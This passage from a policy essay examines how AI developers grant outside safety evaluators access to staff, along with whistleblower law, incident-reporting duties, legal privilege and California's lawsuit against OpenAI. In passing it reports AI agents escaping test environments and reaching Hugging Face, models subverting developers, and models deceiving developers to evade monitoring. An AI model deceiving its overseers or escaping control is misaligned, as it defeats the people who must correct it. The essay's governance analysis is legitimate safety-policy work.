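People who spoke to Reuters said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile with the terms of the summer pilot, although the company may have changed its approach since then.

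The companies have a legitimate reason for some control, because an evaluator who works inside two laboratories could carry secrets from one to the other, even by accident. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at the same time. The bar on simultaneous work would protect secrets without discouraging witnesses much, but having a company observer in the room could discourage them more.

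An evaluator can also become part of a security inquiry. OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as a suspected leaker, which he denies, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI can approve the individual members of many assessment teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine notes that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) If OpenAI rejected someone it suspected of leaking, its security staff and its critics would probably disagree about whether that was ordinary caution or retaliation. A fairer procedure would let the company object on stated grounds and have someone outside both the company and the evaluator's organisation decide.

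METR's own security rules, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), include giving unreleased models codenames and restricting the code for each evaluation to the people working on it. METR also praises staff who handle confidentiality carefully and encourages them to report possible lapses in a dedicated channel. This combination of need-to-know access and encouragement to report mistakes is roughly what METR would want from a developer. In August it disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of an access key for public models. It believed that neither had exposed sensitive information.

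### When the excluded subject is the cause

In the 2 a.m. case, Anthropic's exclusions would hardly matter. METR could examine the edit log, the review procedure and the confusing screen without learning anything about the model's architecture. The engineer could describe what she saw without revealing customer data.

Architecture would matter much more if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor and its agents then did something harmful that nobody noticed. An employee who thought the design was responsible could not explain it to METR. OpenAI's researchers had raised a similar concern before they were dismissed, and Anthropic's exclusion would cover the same subject. Companies have reason to guard designs that competitors could copy, but an evaluator who can't ask about them may blame a weak monitor for a failure that the design made likely.

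Anthropic could still let METR publish the effect of a confidential design change without revealing how the change works. To use an invented figure, METR might report that the change reduced the number of visible reasoning steps by 40%, if Anthropic gave it the measurement. To check the cause, Anthropic could let one vetted specialist see the design, who would tell METR only whether it explains the failure. METR would have to trust that specialist, so both organizations should have a say in who is chosen.

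If the company's lawyers run the security interviews, withholding their privileged notes from METR helps keep the inquiries separate. But a company could also send a lawyer to every interview after an incident and claim privilege over all of them. METR would then have to question the same witnesses itself, so it needs a right to interview people who have already spoken to the lawyers.

### OpenAI's rules since the dismissals

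The dismissed researchers had asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. Its November agreements partly do this by specifying who some evaluators may talk to. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by ITPro, assessors get access to "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", depending on what each evaluation needs.

Apollo Research's terms are the most detailed on employees. Apollo has a six-person team inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's list of approved contacts approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list.

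This arrangement is close to ideal for a security officer, since the company can find out about every contact. It also helps approved engineers, who no longer have to guess whether they may talk to Apollo. But an engineer who isn't on the list would have to let her employer know that she had something to say. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A list that the company draws up in advance can easily have the same blind spots as the company. Von Arx also pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they might otherwise find out whom to ask.

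Apollo also cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a good argument for requiring corroboration, because employees can misremember, repeat rumours or hold grudges, and a false accusation in a public report would be hard to take back. But OpenAI itself confirms the claims about OpenAI. Suppose the engineer in the 2 a.m. case tells Apollo that her manager said in a corridor to stop waking reviewers. No record exists, so Apollo has to ask the company to attest to the conversation. The company would presumably ask the manager, who may deny it and will now know that someone has talked. If only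 three people heard the instruction and one of them is on the approved list, he can guess who talked.

Apollo could reduce this risk by asking OpenAI to attest to the general practice, for example that engineers had made 35 of their last 40 night-time edits without approval. The edit logs would support that statement, and OpenAI would not have to disclose the corridor conversation. But readers would still not learn that a manager had encouraged the habit.

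Apollo's terms also include some protections. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's summer pilot | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside | Six | Two | Six |
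| Contact with employees | Staff may share as with a colleague, outside excluded subjects | Some technical staff, with evaluators accompanied on site | Approved staff; OpenAI joins in before others can talk in substance |
| Control of publication | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Broad summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Redactions of confidential information; employee accounts need attestation or independent proof |
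| Can the evaluator discuss redactions? | Yes, including whether they were justified | Not independently | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |

The other three November agreements offer less to a witness. Mother Jones reports that Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR can set its own priorities, but only within an assessment of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo's assessment is also about models, including whether they have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. An engineer who saw a relevant alert and heard a manager dismiss it would have useful evidence for that question, but one who knew only that a colleague had been careless with a prompt probably would not.

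Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, objected that evaluators need employee-level access and should not be brought in just to do a specific job. OpenAI told critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed all four organisations but thought the terms fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised in September. A narrow scope may be adequate for an ordinary assessment of a model, but after an incident whose cause is unknown, the evaluator can't know in advance which employees or subjects will matter.

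### What a workable rule would specify

A company can meet many demands of both the security and learning positions if it settles a few questions before an incident. The following rule is an untested proposal based on the problems in these arrangements.

| Question | What security needs | What learning needs | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may talk to the evaluator? | A list of authorised outsiders | Access to anyone who knows something | Name the outsiders, and let every employee involved in the incident speak to them |
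| What may they discuss? | Protection for designs and customer data | A full account of the cause | List excluded subjects with examples, and use a vetted specialist if one may be the cause |
| Which channel may they use? | A record in case of a leak | No routine reading by the employer | Keep messages under seal with a third party |
| When may security open the record? | Access when there is evidence of a leak | No searches on a hunch | Require an outside person to approve a search for specific material |
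| What if someone says too much? | Quick notice, to limit the damage | No punishment for an honest slip | Protect anyone who reports a slip within a day, unless it was deliberate or reckless |
| What must the evaluator pass on? | Warning of further harm | Confidence that other answers stay private | Report imminent harm at once, and tell witnesses so beforehand |

The sealed record is the most useful item because it addresses the worst conflict in the OpenAI case, over Korbak's Signal messages to Greenblatt. Under this rule, OpenAI would have told Korbak at the start to use the sealed channel. When it suspected a leak about Astra's design, it could have asked the outside person to search his messages for that design. If the search found nothing, security staff would not have read the rest of his conversation with an investigator. The rule would not stop someone from leaking through a private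 phone, but a message sent that way would no longer look like part of the job.

The company also needs to say what happens when a witness becomes a suspect. The reported terms of these agreements mostly cover access and publication, so it is unclear whether METR could keep interviewing an employee whom security staff had begun to investigate. A simple answer would be for METR to finish with everyone else and postpone that employee's interview until security staff had interviewed her. Nobody should use her earlier answers to METR against her without proving the same facts from another source. If the company then disciplines her, it should give her the reason in writing, including which rule she broke, so that her colleagues don't have to wonder whether she was punished for talking to METR.

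A developer could put all of this in writing and still break it. The evaluator can't reinstate a dismissed engineer. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter that lists protection from retaliation among the minimum conditions for evaluations, but the letter doesn't bind the companies. An evaluator's main sanction is publicity. Anthropic's terms let METR report on the company's practices without a veto, so METR could publish that the company had punished a witness. Under the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot, OpenAI could have redacted such a finding, and METR could not have independently told anyone about the redaction.

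## What the law protects and what it can compel

Statutes and a treaty protect safety interviews in aviation, but AI developers can offer witnesses only their own promises. Those promises do not bind courts or regulators, which can usually demand the interview notes.

### Who could demand the interview notes

Suppose the engineer in the 2 a.m. case tells a safety interviewer that she knew the prompt was live, and that she skipped review because her manager had told her to stop waking reviewers. The interviewer writes this down.

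A prosecutor who suspects sabotage could get the notes with a grand jury subpoena and use them to show that she knew what she was editing. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, she could refuse to answer the prosecutor's own questions, but that right generally doesn't reach back to what she told a private employer. (In *Garrity v. New Jersey*, in 1967, the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using statements that police officers had made under threat of dismissal. That case concerned a public employer.)

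A state attorney general could subpoena the same notes to find out whether the company had misled customers about its checks. Someone whom the chatbot defamed could sue and ask for them in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. That person could use the manager's instruction as evidence of negligence. If the company dismissed the engineer for skipping review, she might want the notes too, because her colleagues' interviews could show that they all skipped it and kept their jobs.

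Only the prosecutor is mainly interested in what the engineer intended. The others want to know what the company knew and tolerated, which gives the company its own reasons to keep the notes secret, though it may say it is protecting its witnesses. It can't shred the notes, because a company that expects a lawsuit or an investigation has to preserve relevant records. A judge can limit who reads them, but the engineer can't count on that when she decides how much to say.

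### Protection for the person who speaks

Whistleblower laws protect people who report a danger or a breach of the law, but they do much less for someone who admits a mistake.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour would probably qualify, but an engineer who edits prompts probably would not. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of legal violations.

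The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act's rules, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, and an unapproved political sentence falls far short of that.

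The people she may tell are also limited to the Attorney General, federal authorities, anyone with authority over her, and other covered employees with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern only to METR could not rely on this part of the act.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. They must send each person who reports through it monthly updates on the investigation, and share the disclosures every quarter with their officers and directors, except those whom a disclosure accuses. Anonymity would give little protection to the engineer in the 2 a.m. case, because describing what she saw on her screen that night would identify her.

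If a company punishes a covered employee for a protected disclosure, she can sue. She must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 requires a court considering a temporary order, such as one keeping her in her job, to weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees. The dismissed OpenAI researchers described such an effect.

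These rules are hard to apply when the report includes an admission. Suppose a covered employee reports that a safety monitor was off for a week, and adds that she switched it off by accident. The company may not punish her for reporting, but it may discipline her for the accident if it can prove that it would have done so without the report. If it learned of the accident only from her report, it is hard to say what it would have done otherwise. SB 53 has no rule for this case, so a court would have to decide whether the company could still discipline her for it.

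The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers more people. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends this protection to reports of infringements of the act. Staff may report inside the company or directly to an authority, and an employer that dismisses them afterwards must prove it had other grounds. Like SB 53, though, the directive protects the report, not earlier conduct. Under Article 21, a person remains liable under ordinary law for acts that were not necessary for revealing the breach. The engineer made her edit before she reported anything, so it would fall under that exception.

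The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter, which xAI signed, calls for a "healthy risk culture." The chapter's examples of how a company might demonstrate one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, yearly reminders of the whistleblower policy, and no retaliation against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. A company could read "comfortable raising concerns" as covering a colleague who admits an error, but the retaliation example is about people who report a risk.

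Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

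The bill sets a lower bar than SB 53. It would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring a catastrophe or a violation of law (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* gives the example of an employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee for warning the government, because protections for private-sector workers generally depend on specific kinds of wrongdoing. The paper also reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

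The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* protects people who give information to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General or members of Congress. A further clause covers those who initiate, testify in or assist an investigation, which is closer to what a witness does after an incident. An engineer who told a federal investigator that her team had muted its alerts would have a claim if the company then dismissed her for talking. But the protection is for the "lawful act" of giving information, so if she had muted the alerts herself, the company could still argue that it dismissed her for that.

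### Duties to report an incident

The same laws require companies to report some incidents to the government. A company may then have to describe an incident before it knows whether anyone meant to cause it.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must the report state a suspected human cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
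| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | The same definition as California's | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A "serious incident" involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Not as a separate item |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | It asks for root causes, including failed or circumvented safeguards, but not for a suspect |

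*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the definitions behind these duties. The EU's deadlines depend on harm that has already happened, whereas California's definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York first planned to use thresholds such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, then adopted California's definition.

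The 2 a.m. edit would not meet California's or New York's definition. In the EU, lawyers could argue whether a political answer infringed obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the company could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

In California, an employee who copied a model's weights might not trigger a report. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The EU Code of Practice treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. California does require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", so they must plan for insider threats even though few insider incidents are reportable.

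A California report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. A company could truthfully write that someone had changed a safeguard without approval and leave out that it suspected an engineer of sabotage. The company may amend the report later but does not have to. However, the act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that blamed a software fault while its security staff were preparing a case against an employee could break the law.

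Leaving out the suspect is probably right in the first 15 days. The investigation may clear the engineer, and a regulator's file naming her would be hard to correct. But if nobody adds the cause later, the government can't count how often insiders cause incidents, the figure most needed to estimate the starting probability of sabotage. A later report could give the category of cause without naming anyone.

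A bill in the US Senate would require much more. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a proposal from 29 September 2026 that would apply to AI companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. They would have to report known or suspected sabotage, theft or manipulation of their models, within 72 hours if it posed an acute national security risk. It is hard to decide what should count as "suspected". In the illustrative calculation for the 2 a.m. case, an unreviewed night-time edit raised the probability of sabotage to 15%. Requiring reports at that level would produce many about innocent engineers, but letting companies wait until they are fairly sure would delay reports of real sabotage.

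### Privilege belongs to the company

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. For American companies, the leading case is *Upjohn Co. v. United States*. Upjohn, a drug company, learned that a foreign subsidiary had made payments to government officials to win business. Its lawyers sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed them and other employees. The tax authorities then demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had extended the privilege only to the senior people who directed the company's response. In 1981 the Supreme Court rejected that limit, because junior employees often have the information a company's lawyers need.

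If a lawyer interviewed the engineer about the 2 a.m. edit, attorney-client privilege would usually let the company refuse to hand over what she said. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still get the edit log, call her as a witness, and ask her under oath whether she had skipped review.

Because the client is the company, its lawyers normally start such an interview with an "Upjohn warning". They tell the employee that they represent the company and not her, that the conversation is privileged, and that the company alone may decide to waive the privilege and share what she said with others, including the government. The company may have good reason to do so, because the US Justice Department treats companies more leniently when they disclose what they know about the individuals involved in a crime. If an engineer admitted to a lawyer that she knew the prompt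 was live, the company could later pass this on to help its own case.

The privilege can also prevent the rest of the company from learning what the lawyers know. If the lawyers shared their notes with the whole prompt team, or with METR, a court might decide the company had given up the privilege, so the lawyers have a reason to keep their notes from the safety team as well.

In 2019 a hacker took the personal data of about 100 million of Capital One's American customers and applicants. The bank's law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate and report to the lawyers. Customers suing the bank asked for the report, and in May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. A district judge upheld the order a month later. The work-product doctrine protects documents a party prepares because of litigation, but the court found that Mandiant would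 have written much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, had first paid for the investigation from a business budget, and had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

The ruling is reasonable, since a company shouldn't be able to hide an ordinary investigation by having a law firm sign the contract. But wide circulation of the report counted against the bank, so the ruling discourages companies from sharing findings widely, which is what makes a safety review useful. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examined the results through more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others. It found that lawyers often told forensic firms to leave out recommendations and limited who could read the findings,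 and that some firms wrote no report at all. If a developer handled the 2 a.m. edit that way, its account of the night would be well protected, but it might not fix the similarity between the engineers' test and live windows.

A company can avoid some of this by keeping legal advice separate from the safety review. The lawyers would hold their own interviews and advise on liability, while the safety team would write its review assuming that a court might read it. Safety testimony could still be disclosed in court, but employees would learn less if lawyers ran both inquiries.

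Legal privilege may be narrower in Europe. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* that advice from a company's in-house lawyers was not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. The Commission also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and in-house advice may not be privileged in those investigations either.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

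California has tried to compel answers about the Hugging Face attack. The state announced a formal investigation in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while telling the public that its testing was strictly controlled. He claims this was a public nuisance and violated California's Unfair Competition Law.

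The complaint also attacks OpenAI's answers to the state's subpoenas. The Vanguard USA, relaying a report by CyberScoop, quotes the complaint as saying that the company supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts", along with redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office says OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state counts 80 or more of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents that many times during testing, and that the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

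OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information, but he did not directly answer the allegation about the subpoenas.

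No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI may have withheld material because of privilege, trade secrets or other companies' security, or it may have needed more time. Only 48 days passed between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, and large companies often take months to produce documents. If the complaint is accurate, though, the state received very little about what OpenAI's own staff knew. External communications are unlikely to explain why tests continued after the alerts that Congressman Casar described. If lawyers interviewed the staff involved, OpenAI could probably withhold the notes, and the state would have to question those people itself.

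Employees can also go to the state on their own. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53 would protect a covered employee who did so if she reasonably believed OpenAI had violated the act or posed a catastrophic danger. Others would have to rely on the general whistleblower statute, which also protects employees who give information to a public body's investigation if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of law.

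The case gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to be wary of blameless reviews. Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. If an engineer had written in a candid internal review that her team ignored an alert to meet a launch date, that review would have been one of the state's best exhibits. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty is hard to estimate because a court could count violations in different ways. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits and change how it operates.

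### Proposals for confidential reporting

SB 53 exempts incident reports and covered employees' reports from California's public records act, but it does not keep them from the people who enforce the law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, may pass both kinds of report to other state agencies, the Legislature or the federal government. NASA's aviation reporting scheme, by contrast, keeps a pilot's identity from the regulator that could punish the pilot.

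The main proposals in Congress differ on whether companies would have to report. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). After the California lawsuit, few company lawyers would recommend a voluntary report unless Congress limited its use as evidence. The FRONTIER Act would make reporting compulsory for the developers of the most capable models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Act would also have independent organisations review those developers and would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The latest version reportedly expands incident reporting and overrides only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

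These proposals mostly concern reports by companies, and a company can report only what its staff tell it. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. They want developers to preserve the organisational background of an incident, such as who had to approve a change and how staff could escalate a concern.

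Congress could adapt an American health care law, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, for AI developers. Under the act, hospitals can send information about errors to specialised organisations, and that information is privileged in most lawsuits. The privilege does not cover patients' original medical records. Nor does it apply in a criminal case if a judge reads the material in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime that nobody can reasonably get elsewhere. The act also prohibits employers from punishing staff for reporting in good faith.

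An equivalent for AI developers would have to be federal, because a California statute could not bind federal prosecutors. To be workable, it would also need to leave several things unprotected:

- *Logs, prompts and approval records.* Otherwise a company could make its records secret by attaching them to an interview.
- *Conduct.* Only the engineer's words would have protection. If a confession wiped out the act itself, a saboteur could protect himself by confessing first.
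- *Deliberate harm and knowing lies.* A judge, not the employer, should decide whether an interview contains evidence of either, because an employer could call any awkward witness a saboteur.
- *Imminent danger*, as under a company's own rules.

It is harder to decide whether the protection should cover the company too. If a state can use the engineer's words against her employer, the employer's lawyers will discourage the interview. If it can't, the company could put its most damaging facts into protected interviews and hope nobody finds them elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would let regulators read the interviews but require them to prove any violation from other evidence, much as American law treats the NTSB's findings on cause.

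The statute would also need an exception for people whom the interview could clear. Suppose prosecutors charge the engineer with sabotage, and a colleague has told the safety team that he borrowed her laptop that night. Her lawyers would need his statement, even though the company had promised him that nobody outside the safety team would see it.
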